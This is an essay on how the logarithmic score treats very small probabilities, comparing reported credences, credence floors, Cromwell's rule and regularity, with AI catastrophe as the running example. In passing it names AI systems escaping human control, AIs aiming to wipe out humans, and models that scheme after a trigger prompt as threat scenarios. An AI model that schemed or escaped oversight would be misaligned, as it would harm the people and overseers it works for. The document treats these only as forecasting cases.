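# Credences in rare AI catastrophes under logarithmic scoring

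## The log score and its unlimited penalty

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast against the outcome. Statisticians use scoring rules to compare forecasters, and forecasting tournaments use them to award prizes. The logarithmic score, or log score, is one of the two best known. Under it, when an event happens, a forecaster loses more points the lower the probability they gave it. The loss has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gave the event a probability of zero loses infinitely many points.

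On most questions, people rarely give probabilities near zero. Catastrophes from artificial intelligence are an exception. These are events in which AI systems, through accident, misuse or escape from human control, kill a large share of humanity. Many people think such a catastrophe very unlikely, which can mean 1%, one in a thousand, one in a million or zero. If the catastrophe happens, the penalties for these answers differ greatly under the log score. Which probability should someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely believe, and which should they report?

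### Credence, report and proper scores

A credence is how probable a person thinks a claim is. A report is the probability that person states and is scored on. The two can differ, as when someone with a credence of 1% reports 5% to be cautious, or 0% to avoid sounding alarmist.

Some scoring rules reward exaggeration. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines asking a friend for a weather forecast and paying her an amount equal to the probability she gave to the weather that occurs. If she believes the chances are 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain, she can expect 0.54 for reporting those probabilities and 0.70 for claiming to be certain of sun. The same payment rewards forecasters for reporting a probability of zero for rare events. A forecaster with a credence of 1% expects 0.9802 for reporting 1% and 0.99 for reporting 0.

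A proper score removes the temptation. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if the forecaster's expected score, worked out from her own credence, is at least as good for the honest report as for any other. It is strictly proper if no other report does as well. (The extra word matters, because a score that gives everybody 0 whatever they say is proper too, and useless.)

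The log score and its main rival, the Brier score, are both strictly proper. Write q for the report that some event will happen. The log score is

- ln q if the event happens,
- ln(1 − q) if it does not,

where ln is the natural logarithm. A perfect forecast gets 0 and every other forecast gets a negative number, which people measure in units called nats. The Brier score is the squared gap between the report and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 or 0. That makes it (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not, so it lies between 0 and 1, and lower is better. Authors differ over signs and factors of two in the Brier score, which changes nothing of substance.

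The table gives the penalties for five reports. The log scores appear with their minus signs removed, so that every entry is a loss.

| Report | Log penalty (nats), event happens | Log penalty (nats), no event | Brier penalty, event happens | Brier penalty, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.105 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.0101 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.0010 | 0.998 | 0.000001 |
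| One in a million | 13.8 | 0.000001 | 0.999998 | 0.000000000001 |
| 0 | infinite | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under the Brier score, if the event happens, a forecaster who called it impossible does about 2% worse than one who gave it a 1% probability. Under the log score, each tenfold reduction in the forecast probability adds another 2.30 nats to the penalty, without limit. The online course text *Scoring Rules* says this sensitivity to small probabilities could be good or bad, depending on what one wants to reward.

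MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, points out that the log score gives the same total whether one scores several independent events separately or together. For example, a forecaster who gives 50% to one event and 20% to an unrelated one gives 10% to both happening, and ln 0.5 plus ln 0.2 is ln 0.1. The sum of her log scores on unrelated questions is therefore the logarithm of the probability she gave to everything that happened. If she gave zero probability to any one of those outcomes, the probabilities multiply to zero and her total score is minus infinity. MacKay compares this case to a gambler who stakes the entire bank on the wrong outcome and is then out of the game.

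The statistician I. J. Good proposed the log score in his 1952 paper *Rational Decisions*, later reprinted in an anthology as Good (1992), as a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the log score underpins every score on that forecasting website. People who train machine-learning models use it with the sign reversed and call it "log loss", a name that also appears in the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026).

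### What a wrong number costs on average

The table gives the loss after the fact. Before the outcome is in, the useful quantity is regret: the expected score a forecaster gives up by reporting q when the probability is p. Reporting q brings an expected log score of p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Reporting p would bring p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Subtract the one from the other and the regret is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

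This expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, as strict properness requires.

Regret under the log score is also asymmetric. A forecaster whose credence is 1% but who reports one in a million has a regret of about 0.082 nats. If she believes one in a million and reports 1%, her regret is about 0.010 nats, roughly an eighth as much. If she reports 0 while holding any positive credence, her regret is infinite, whereas a forecaster who is certain that nothing will happen and reports 1% has a regret of only 0.0101 nats. Under the Brier score, regret is (p − q)², which is the same in both directions.

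The log score penalizes even small errors more heavily when p is near zero. MacKay's formulas imply that for a report q close to p, the log regret is about (q − p)² / (2p(1 − p)). This is twice the Brier regret for the same error when p is 50%, and about fifty times when p is 1%.

Neyman interprets the formula in two ways. In the first, p is what the forecaster believes and q is what she says, so the regret is the expected score she loses by lying. In the second, p is the correct probability and q is what she sincerely but mistakenly believes, so the regret is the expected score she loses through honest error. A strictly proper score gives her a reason not to lie, but it doesn't show whether her credence was any good to begin with. With rare catastrophes, a bad credence is usually a bigger worry than a lie.

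### One forecaster, a thousand routine questions and a catastrophe

Suppose a forecaster answers a thousand routine questions, on topics such as elections, prices and product launches, plus one question about whether AI will cause a catastrophe before some date. Her final score is the sum of her scores on all the questions. She beats a rival by 0.01 nats on each routine question, which gives her a lead of 10 nats. On the last question, the rival assigns the catastrophe a probability of 10%.

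If no catastrophe comes, the rival loses 0.105 nats for that caution and she pulls a little further ahead. If one does come and she reported 0.1%, she loses 4.6 nats more than the rival and keeps about half her lead. If she reported one in a million, she loses 11.5 nats more and falls behind. If she reported 0, she could never recover, however many routine questions there were and however well she did on them.

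A forecaster can reduce her exposure to a large penalty by reporting a higher probability. Moving from 0.1% to 1% lowers her score by 0.009 nats if the event doesn't happen and raises it by 2.30 if it does. Metaculus makes the same comparison at the other end of the scale, between 99% and 99.9%, and advises its users to keep extreme probabilities for cases where they are sure. But if she makes the same change on every routine question where she would otherwise have said 0.1%, the small losses add up to 2.30 nats after about 254 questions on which nothing happened.

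MacKay describes a similar case, an earthquake forecaster whose correct forecast is nearly always below one in a million. He gives her a somewhat different proper score, under which she loses a share of her usual pay equal to her forecast and also pays the logarithmic penalty if the earthquake comes. Raising her forecast to one in ten would cost her almost a tenth of her pay almost every time, but it would reduce the extra loss in an earthquake from the logarithm of a million to the logarithm of ten.

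The Metaculus user jzima (2017) asked *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, which covers extinction from any cause. About 1,700 people have answered, and the community forecast is 1%. The top factor listed as raising the risk is the possibility of AI smarter than humans with the goal of wiping them out.

The penalty may not deter forecasters from entering too low a probability on an extinction question, though. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* repeats a half-joke from Metaculus that the best strategy is to enter the lowest number the site allows, since either humanity survives and the forecaster gets the points, or it does not and nobody cares about the points. The commenter suspects that some forecasters take this seriously. The joke is correct about incentives, because the penalty can only influence a forecaster who expects someone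 to be around to apply it, or who cares about the score as a measure of how good her credence was. We therefore have to assume that the forecaster with the thousand questions meets one of these conditions.

### Three things called a floor

A natural response to an infinite penalty is to put a floor under the numbers. People use "floor" for three different devices, which are easy to confuse because they can all produce the same worst case. With any of them set at 0.1%, an otherwise honest forecaster can lose at most 6.91 nats on the catastrophe question.

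A credence floor is a fixed positive number below which no credence may fall. Under a floor of 0.1%, a person whose evidence points to one in a million would have to believe 0.1%, and bet and plan accordingly. This is a much stronger demand than Cromwell's rule, which statisticians named after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Scottish army to "think it possible you may be mistaken". As MacKay describes it, the rule forbids only probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, so it allows a credence of one in a billion.

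Limiting the probabilities that forecasters can report doesn't change what they believe. Metaculus accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, so a user with a credence of one in a million enters 0.1%, but her credence stays the same. The limit also caps the penalty, which would otherwise be unlimited. On the site's Baseline scale, where a report of 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast would score 100, the worst possible score is −897.

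Forecasters also impose such limits on themselves. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus' own analyses of forecasting bots, found that 38% of the winning bots in the autumn 2025 tournament kept their predictions within a minimum and a maximum. The share was 47% among the top fifteen winners and 29% among the bottom half of the winners. The suggested explanation is that one confident mistake, from a misread question or stale news, can erase a season's gains, while the reward for being extreme and right is small. That is plausible, but it rests on a survey with 39 respondents, and the mistakes are mostly those of unreliable software. There is good reason to stop a bot that sometimes misreads questions from ever predicting 0.1%, but it is less clear that the same reason applies to a careful person answering one particular question.

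The remaining device is a floored score, which caps the penalty by treating any probability below a set value as if it were that value. With a floor of one in a thousand, a forecaster who believes and reports a probability of one in a million loses 6.91 nats instead of 13.8 if the catastrophe happens. Metaculus does something similar on questions with a numerical answer, adding a small uniform component to every forecast distribution so that no outcome has a density near zero.

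These devices respectively change what a person believes, what she may report, and how others grade her, so an argument for one does not necessarily support the others. For example, a tournament organiser may want to limit reports because people make typing errors, but those errors are no reason to think a catastrophe more likely.

The forecaster with the thousand questions and the one catastrophe has four options. She can report the credence she holds, however small, and accept the resulting score. She can set a floor and never report a probability of catastrophe below it. She can derive a lower bound from doubt about her own reasoning, since the argument that led her to one in a million might be wrong, and the catastrophe would be more likely if it were. Or she can ask for a different score that limits the penalty on any single question.

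## First answer: report the credence you hold

The simplest option is to keep the log score and report whatever credence one holds, whether that is 1% or one in a million. People who defend this answer think the infinite penalty is less serious than it looks, because it falls only on a forecaster who reported exactly zero. An honest forecaster who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely expects only a very small penalty from the possibility that it happens.

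### Why the honest report has the best expected score

Let p be a forecaster's credence in a catastrophe and q her report. Her expected log score is

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

If a forecaster with credence p raises her report q slightly, her expected score gains at the rate p/q from the chance that the catastrophe happens and loses at the rate (1 − p)/(1 − q) from the chance that it doesn't. When q is below p, the gain is above 1 and the loss is below 1, so she should raise her report. When q is above p, the loss is larger, so she should lower her report. Her expected score peaks only at q = p, which makes the log score strictly proper. For example, a forecaster with a credence of 1% who plans to report 0.5% would gain at a rate of 2 by raising her report and lose at a rate of only 0.995.

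This argument works only for a credence p strictly between 0 and 1. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), which proves the same result with calculus, treats certainty separately. If p is 0, the expected score is ln(1 − q), and the best report is q = 0.

The proof also applies only to forecasters who want the highest expected score, and some people care about risk as well. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success. Her pay is 100 minus 100 times the squared error of her forecast. If she reports 75%, she earns 93.75 on success and 43.75 on failure, or 81.25 on average. If she reports 50%, she earns 75 whatever happens, which a sufficiently cautious analyst will prefer. Risk-averse forecasters tend to move their reports towards 50% in this way, so for a rare event they tend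 to report a probability higher than their credence.

Under the log score, the shading can be large. Liu and Saona model risk aversion by giving a payment z the utility −e^(−θz), where a higher θ means a stronger dislike of risk. If a forecaster with this utility is paid her log score, a short calculation shows that her best report has odds equal to her true odds raised to the power 1/(1 + θ). When θ is 1, she takes the square root of the odds, so she reports a credence of 1% as about 9%, and a credence of one in a million as 0.1%, which is a thousand times too high. Liu and Saona show that an organiser who knows θ can adjust the payments so that her best report is again her true credence.

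### The expected penalty for a rare event

A forecaster who reports her credence p in a catastrophe loses −ln p if it happens. Because she thinks it will happen with probability p, this penalty adds −p ln p to her expected loss. The addition is 0.23 nats at a credence of 10%, 0.046 at 1%, 0.0069 at 0.1% and 0.000014 at one in a million. Each tenfold reduction in her credence adds 2.30 nats to the penalty but also makes it ten times less likely in her view.

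The expected penalty, −p ln p, is largest when its slope, −ln p − 1, is zero. This happens at p = 1/e, or about 37%, where the expected penalty is also 1/e, about 0.37 nats. The expected penalty approaches zero as p does. With p written as e^(−t), it equals t/e^t, and e^t grows much faster than t.

McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, adds that the penalties are modest for any forecaster who avoids zero. If something happens that she thought had a one-in-a-trillion chance, she loses about 40 bits, or 28 nats. He also thinks the infinite penalty for reporting zero is fair. Someone with zero credence in an event that is happening would keep taking and losing bets against it, perhaps concluding that she was hallucinating her losses. Bayes' rule supports this, since it updates a credence by multiplying it by a finite factor, which leaves a credence of zero unchanged.

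If a forecaster is certain that no catastrophe will happen and honestly reports zero, her expected score contains zero times minus infinity, which ordinary arithmetic leaves undefined. McCutcheon follows the convention of counting this product as zero. This is reasonable because an expected score is an average over the outcomes she thinks possible, and she thinks only one is. It also agrees with the limit of −p ln p as p approaches zero. But a forecaster who reports zero while holding some positive credence still has infinite regret, and a certain forecaster still scores minus infinity if a catastrophe happens.

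As a catastrophe's probability p approaches zero, its contribution to the expected penalty also approaches zero if the report equals p. If the report is instead e^(−1/p), that contribution is p times 1/p, which is 1 nat however small p becomes.

The economist Reinhard Selten, whom McCutcheon quotes, made the related complaint in 1998 that the log score is too sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. He argued that there is usually no good theoretical reason to call something one in a hundred thousand rather than one in ten billion, yet the choice can decide which of two theories scores better. People face the same problem when they try to put a number on a catastrophe they consider far-fetched.

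McCutcheon replies with a coin toss that can come up heads, tails or "other", such as landing on edge. Suppose "other" has a true probability of 10^(−5). A forecaster who gives it 10^(−10) loses only about 0.0001 nats per toss on average, and one who gives it 10^(−50) loses about 0.001. To lose a lot on average, she would have to give it an absurdly small probability, such as 10^(−1,000,000,000), and she would then lose about 23,000 nats per toss.

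I think... this reply works for averages over many tosses.

If a single coin lands on its edge, a forecaster who gave that outcome a probability of one in ten billion scores 11.5 nats worse than one who gave the true probability, as Selten feared. The reply also assumes that the true probability is tiny, which is what people dispute about AI catastrophe.

### Many questions, one credence

Suppose a forecaster must give the same report q on n questions, and the event happens on k of them. Her total score is

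k ln q + (n − k) ln(1 − q).

Dividing by n gives the expected score from the proof above, with k/n in place of p. Her best single report is therefore k/n, the share of questions on which the event happened.

Suppose a forecaster reports the same probability on each of 1,000 questions, and the event happens in one of them. The best report is 0.1%, which gives a total score of −7.9 nats. Reporting one in a million would score −13.8, and reporting 1% would score −14.6. The 1% report scores worst of the three even though the event happened, because it loses a little on each of the other 999 questions.

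Reporting k/n also gives the best Brier score in hindsight, so this isn't a special merit of the log score. When k is 0, that report is zero, which would bring an infinite log penalty if the event happened on the next question. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) notes that giving zero to a possible event conflicts with Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the probability at 1/(n + 2) after n questions without an event.

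Before she knows the outcomes, she can still work out which of two reports is better for a given probability. The expected loss from reporting 0.1% instead of 1% equals the expected gain when 2.30p = 0.00905(1 − p), or when p is about 0.39% (one in 255). The table gives the same calculation for other pairs.

| Reports compared | Gain from the lower report, no event (nats) | Loss from the lower report, event happens (nats) | Equally good at |
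|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 1% | 0.0953 | 2.30 | 4.0% (one in 25) |
| 1% and 0.1% | 0.00905 | 2.30 | 0.39% (one in 255) |
| 1% and one in a million | 0.01005 | 9.21 | 0.11% (about one in 920) |
| 0.1% and one in a million | 0.0010 | 6.91 | 0.014% (about one in 6,900) |

If a forecaster with a credence of 0.2% could only report 1% or one in a million, 1% would give her the better expected logarithmic score, although it is five times too high. One in a million would give her the better expected Brier score, because that score always favours the report closer to her credence. But she can report 0.2% instead. With a credence of 0.39%, reports of 1% and 0.1% have equal expected logarithmic scores, and an honest report of 0.39% beats both by about 0.0024 nats.

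### What a cap on the penalty would cost

Another reason to accept the infinite penalty is that avoiding it means giving up something else. Suppose a question has three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe caused by misuse, and a catastrophe caused by AI systems escaping control. It seems reasonable that a forecaster's score should depend only on the probability she gave to the outcome that happened. Let f(x) be her score when that probability was x. Honesty is best only if she can't gain by moving a little probability from one outcome to another, so p₁f′(p₁) must equal p₂f′(p₂) for any two outcomes in which her credences are p₁ and p₂. With three outcomes, p₁ and p₂ can vary independently, so xf′(x) must be the same for every x. Only a logarithm has this property, up to multiplying and adding constants.

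Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved this in 1966, and McCutcheon showed that it holds even without assuming that f is smooth. So any other proper score for three or more outcomes, including every one with a capped penalty, must sometimes depend on the probabilities given to outcomes that didn't happen. Suppose two forecasters both give 90% to no catastrophe. One gives 5% to each of two kinds of catastrophe, and the other gives them 9% and 1%. If no catastrophe happens, the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors over all three outcomes, is 0.015 for the first forecaster and 0.0182 for the second. The second does worse, although nothing has happened to show which kind of catastrophe was more likely.

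However, this argument favors the log score when the question is which catastrophe will happen, but not when the question is whether one will. On a yes-or-no question, the probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other, so every score, including the Brier score, depends only on the probability given to what happened.

### Which mistake costs more

The asymmetry in regret also applies when the forecaster honestly reports a credence that is wrong. Reporting one in a million when the right probability is 1% loses about eight times as much expected score as reporting 1% when the right probability is one in a million. If she knew that one of these two numbers was right and had to report one of them, she would need to be about 89% sure of one in a million for it to be the better report.

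The same thing happens with smaller mistakes. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that when two forecasts miss the right probability by the same amount in opposite directions, the less confident one gets the better expected log score. If the right probability is 1%, reporting 0.5% instead raises the expected penalty by 0.0019 nats, and reporting 1.5% raises it by 0.0010.

A forecaster who has already thought about how she might be wrong gains nothing by adding a safety margin to small probabilities. If her credence after that reflection is 0.1%, reporting 1% would worsen her expected log score by 0.0067 nats.

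### Honest reports of bad credences

The main objection to the first answer is that properness only rewards honesty. A forecaster who has never thought about AI and puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million gets her best expected score by reporting one in a million, and one who has studied the subject for years and puts it at 10% gets hers by reporting 10%. At least one of them is badly wrong, and we can't tell which from the proof of properness.

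Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this more precise in *AlphaBet*. They trained a language model to search for news and forecast events, and divided its regret into two parts. The information gap is the loss from the model not finding all the available evidence. The reporting gap is the loss from its forecast differing from what the evidence it found supports, whatever the reason.

Suppose the evidence a forecaster has read supports a probability of 1%, but she reasons badly and reports 0.1%. Her reporting gap is 0.014 nats. Suppose also that she hasn't read a safety evaluation that has a 10% chance of raising the right probability to 10% and would otherwise lower it to zero. Her information gap is then 0.023 nats, and her total regret is 0.037. She may still be honest, because 0.1% may be what she sincerely believes.

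A proper score does give her some reason to close both gaps, since better evidence and better reasoning improve her expected score. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, training a model on 1,028 past events improved both its search for evidence and its use of that evidence. But the model learned from how those events turned out, and there aren't enough past AI catastrophes to train a forecaster the same way.

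The size of the penalty does not reliably make up for the lack of practice. Neyman argues that the log score encourages experts to think carefully before they give something a very low probability, and this is true of experts who suspect they may be wrong. More confident forecasters would face a larger penalty if the catastrophe happened, but they also worry about it less. A forecaster who really believes the probability is one in a million expects to lose only about 0.000015 nats on the whole question, so she would consider an afternoon spent checking her reasoning a waste of time.

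Some people may have the opposite problem. In *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, Greenberg (2018) speculates that after a few enormous losses, users of a forecasting app would become too afraid to give confident answers. He compares them to people who fear all dogs after one bite. He offers no measurements, and forecasters wouldn't have much opportunity to become too cautious after an AI catastrophe. But the worry is reasonable for the routine predictions on which people learn to forecast.

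Properness also doesn't settle how bad each mistake is. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* points out that two strictly proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even though both rank a perfect forecaster first. Suppose the right probability is 1%, and one forecaster says one in a million while another says 2.5%. The Brier score ranks the first higher because that report is closer to 1%. The log score ranks the second higher because its regret is 0.006 nats, against 0.082 for the first. Both scores reward honesty, so someone who thinks one in a million is the worse mistake needs a reason beyond properness.

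Defenders of the first answer have a good reply to the main objection. If a forecaster doubts her credence, her credence should already reflect that doubt. McCutcheon describes a credence as the expected value of an uncertain chance. On this view, if she can't decide whether the chance of catastrophe is one in a million or 1%, her credence lies somewhere between the two, and she should report that number. Adding a further margin for doubt would count the same doubt twice.

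This answer is right about what a credence should be, but it is hard to apply because a person can only include the doubts she has noticed. If she reached one in a million through an argument that seems airtight to her, she will sincerely report one in a million, and any error in the argument will carry over to her report. A fixed minimum credence would protect her from this without requiring her to find the flaw.

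## Second answer: keep a fixed minimum credence

A forecaster with a credence floor of 1% keeps her credence in an AI catastrophe at 1% even when she can find no fault in an argument that the chance is one in a million.

The case for a fixed minimum starts from the rule that nobody should give zero credence to something that could happen. It then moves to the much stronger claim that credence should never fall below a set number.

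### Why a credence should not be zero

Bayes' theorem is easiest to use with odds. A credence of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. New evidence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone with a credence of one in a million sees evidence that is a million times more probable if an AI catastrophe is under way than if it is not. Her credence rises to about one half, but if she had started at zero, it would have stayed at zero.

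In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, Lindley (1980) called it "unreasonably rigid" to ignore evidence in this way. He proposed adding a requirement to the usual rules of probability that when a quantity can take only a finite number of values, none of them should have probability zero. He suggested calling it Cromwell's rule. He made an exception for logic, since a long and accurate calculation can determine the millionth digit of π.

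One of Lindley's examples is a scientist who believes that a series of ones and zeros comes from something like a fair coin. After 100 zeros in a row, she still gives the next digit an even chance of being a one, because she left no probability for a biased coin. If she had spread some probability over every possible bias, she would have learned to expect another zero. She would still be unable to predict a series that alternates between zero and one, unless she had also allowed for each digit depending on the one before. Lindley didn't ask scientists to include every such possibility in their calculations. They can use a simple model as long as they are ready to drop it when the data look wrong.

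Cromwell's rule also lets people who disagree settle the matter with evidence. Lindley pointed out that no experiment can decide between a scientist who is certain that something is false and another who thinks it possible. The same is true of a person with zero credence in an AI catastrophe and a person with a credence of 10%. If the sceptic moved to one in a million, the two could at least work out which observations would bring their credences closer.

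The best-known version of this argument on LessWrong, a website about rationality and AI, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (2008). He measures credences in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. Even odds are 0 decibels, a credence of 1% is about −20, and one in ten thousand is about −40. Evidence that is 100 times more probable if the claim is true adds 20 decibels, so it raises one in ten thousand to about 1%. A credence of zero is minus infinity decibels. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* adds that nobody who starts with a positive credence can reach zero through a finite number of ordinary observations, so a person with zero credence in an AI catastrophe can't have reached it from the evidence.

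Nesov, Bloom and PeerInfinity, in *Absolute Certainty*, connect the rule to the log score's infinite penalty. Unlike Lindley, they also apply the rule to mathematics, because a person's knowledge of mathematics is incomplete even though mathematics itself is precise.

None of these authors sets a minimum. Elsewhere, Lindley suggested that a credence of one in a million would be enough for the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, so that astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could still change one's mind.

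### The floor as insurance

A floor limits the forecaster's loss if a catastrophe happens but slightly increases her loss if nothing happens. A floor of 1% caps her loss at 4.61 nats and, compared with a credence of zero, adds at most 0.0101 nats on a question where nothing happens. The table also covers lower floors and the added loss over many questions.

| Floor | Largest loss if the event happens (nats) | Largest cost per question, no event (nats) | Largest cost over 1,000 such questions (nats) |
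|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.0101 | 10.1 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.0010 | 1.0 |
| 0.01% | 9.21 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

On a single question, a hundredth of a nat seems a very small sacrifice for protection against a loss of 13.8 nats, or an infinite one.

But the floor lowers her score on every question where it raises her credence and the event doesn't happen. Take the forecaster who beat her rival by 0.01 nats on each of a thousand routine questions. If a 1% floor had raised her credence from nearly zero on all of them, she would have lost about 10 nats, her whole lead. Most elections and product launches aren't that one-sided, so she would lose less in practice. Someone who forecasts earthquakes every day would lose almost the full 10 nats over a thousand questions. Doubling the number of questions doubles the loss, while the protection on the catastrophe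 question stays the same.

A 1% floor scores better on average than a credence of one in a million only if the events in question happen more than about once in 920 times. The floor is therefore a very bad choice for a forecaster whose small credences are accurate, but it may be a very good one for an overconfident forecaster.

In a discussion started by AGB, an Effective Altruism Forum user, one commenter offers what they consider a weak argument for keeping credences between 1% and 99%. The commenter guesses that when fairly good forecasters think about a new question for a while and become utterly confident, they are wrong between 0.1% and 5% of the time. The commenter's own rate is slightly under 1%, including errors from misreading the question, such as missing the word "not". Even so, the commenter puts the chance of direct human extinction from nuclear war or climate change this century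 below 0.1%.

These are one person's rough estimates, but they show how much the right floor depends on the failure rate. A 1% floor is too low if the rate is 5%. If the rate is 0.1%, a 1% floor is ten times too high and scores slightly worse than saying one in a million with no floor. So a forecaster who picks a floor for its insurance value is estimating how often she is wrong when nearly certain.

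### From "not zero" to "never below 1%"

Philosophers have a principle close to Cromwell's rule, which they call regularity. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, defines it as the requirement that a rational person gives credence 0 to a claim only if the claim is impossible for her, meaning that it is false in every possibility she leaves open. He discusses four arguments for regularity and rejects all of them:

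- The standard formula for updating on evidence divides by the probability of that evidence. If a person gave the evidence a probability of zero, she would have to divide by zero.
- A credence of zero can never rise, however strong the evidence, which was Lindley's complaint.
- A person with zero credence in an event should think $0 a fair price for promising to pay $1 if it happens. She could then lose money on the bet but could never gain any.
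- Zero ought to mean "impossible". Giving it to something merely far-fetched puts that thing on a level with a contradiction.

Easwaran replies that mathematicians can define conditional probabilities without dividing, so people can learn from evidence to which they gave a probability of zero. A person can also refuse the bet because she sees that it has only a downside, even if her credence in that downside is zero. And she can distinguish the far-fetched from the impossible by keeping track of which possibilities she has ruled out.

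These are good replies, but they don't make it reasonable to give an AI catastrophe a credence of zero. On Easwaran's account, a claim with credence zero can become credible only through evidence that also had credence zero. Evidence of an AI catastrophe would probably include news reports and failing power grids, which everyone gives some probability, so someone who started at zero would still give the catastrophe a credence of zero while it was happening.

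Even if we accept regularity for catastrophes, the four arguments don't require a minimum credence of 1%, or any other specific number. A credence of one in a trillion satisfies all four. We can divide by it, evidence can raise it, it sets a positive price on the bet, and it is greater than the credence in a contradiction.

Regularity even conflicts with a floor. Easwaran imagines someone throwing a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. The chance that its exact centre lands on the vertical line through the middle must be less than one in a thousand, because a strip a thousandth of the board's width contains the whole line. The same reasoning works for every smaller fraction. Yet the dart could land on the line, so regularity requires a credence above zero. To keep regularity in such cases, the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed infinitesimal credences,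 which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Any floor, however low, would forbid them.

AGB suspects that people choose 1% because they are used to percentages. In finance, people often use basis points, or hundredths of a percent. If everybody did, "very unlikely" might by default mean one basis point. Another commenter replies that this isn't about percentages, and that the burden of proof grows as a credence approaches certainty. That demand is sensible, but a forecaster with enough evidence can meet it, whereas a floor stops her from going lower whatever the evidence.

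A fixed minimum can make a forecaster's final credence depend on the order in which she sees the evidence. Suppose the minimum is 1% and she starts there. She then reads about a reassuring test result, which is ten times more probable if no catastrophe is coming, and about an alarming incident, which is ten times more probable if one is. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, they cancel out, and she should end at 1%. If she reads about the incident first, she does, because her credence rises to 9.2% and then falls back to 1%. If she reads about the test first, the minimum keeps her credence at 1% when it should fall to 0.1%, and the incident then raises it to 9.2%.

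She could avoid the problem by keeping a private tally that ignores the floor and applying the floor only when someone asks for her opinion. But the tally would then be what she believes, and the floor would only limit what she reports.

Lindley and Yudkowsky objected to a credence of zero because it prevents people from learning. A floor also prevents learning, though only in one direction. On Yudkowsky's scale, about 40 decibels of evidence separate 1% from one in a million, as much as separate an even chance from one in ten thousand. A forecaster with a 1% floor can't respond to any of that evidence. If safety researchers reduced the risk of catastrophe from 1% to one in ten thousand, her credence would stay at 1%.

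Even people who worry a lot about overconfidence don't usually apply a 1% floor to everything. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* describes a discussion of whether the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the world, in which everyone put the chance below one in a million.

### How the floor depends on the way outcomes are divided

A floor that applies to every possible event contradicts the rules of probability. The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 1, but with a floor of 1%, those of any 101 such outcomes do. For example, the first AI catastrophe can happen in at most one of the 101 months from January 2027 to May 2035. A forecaster with a 1% floor must give each month at least 1%, so her credences add up to at least 101%, even without counting the possibility that there is no catastrophe.

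This would also cost her money. Suppose someone offers her a ticket for each month that pays $1 if the first catastrophe happens in that month. By her own credences, one cent is a fair price for each ticket. All 101 tickets cost $1.01 and pay back at most $1, so she is certain to lose. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the usual view is that anyone open to one has inconsistent credences. One argument for regularity is that without it a person could accept a bet that she might lose but could never win, yet a general floor leads her to accept a set of bets that she is sure to lose.

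The forecaster can avoid the contradiction by applying the floor one period at a time. For each year from 2027 to 2100, she gives a catastrophe a 1% chance if none has happened earlier. Her credence that there is no catastrophe in those 74 years is 0.99⁷⁴, or about 48%, so her credence in a catastrophe by 2100 is about 52%. If she had applied the same floor once, to the whole period, her minimum would have been 1%.

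| How she divides 2027–2100 | Number of periods | Chance by 2100, 1% floor | Chance by 2100, 0.1% floor | Chance by 2100, one-in-a-million floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Years | 74 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.0074% |
| Months | 888 | 99.99% | 59% | 0.089% |
| Days | 27,028 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 2.7% |

Nothing about AI changes from one row to the next. A habit of thinking in years is not a good reason to believe that the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 52%, though a person might have other, good reasons to believe it.

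The same thing happens when people divide a catastrophe by its cause. A reader commenting on *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, a post in the newsletter From the New World, describes being reluctant to give zero to any particular disaster, such as an AI agent trained with the wrong goal, a destructive system that someone builds on purpose, or a model that schemes after a certain prompt. Adding up the small numbers produces a low but real probability of doom. The reader wonders whether the numbers come from good arguments about each disaster or only from the reluctance to say zero. With a 1% floor, ten mutually exclusive disasters total at least 10%, and a longer list raises that minimum.

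*The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives within five years. A commenter replies that it might arrive in any of many decades, that each deserves much less than 1%, and that there is little evidence for favouring the near future. The commenter is right that 1% can't be the minimum for every future decade if there are more than a hundred of them. But the post needs 1% for only one five-year period, and evidence about current AI could support that number. The disagreement should be about that evidence.

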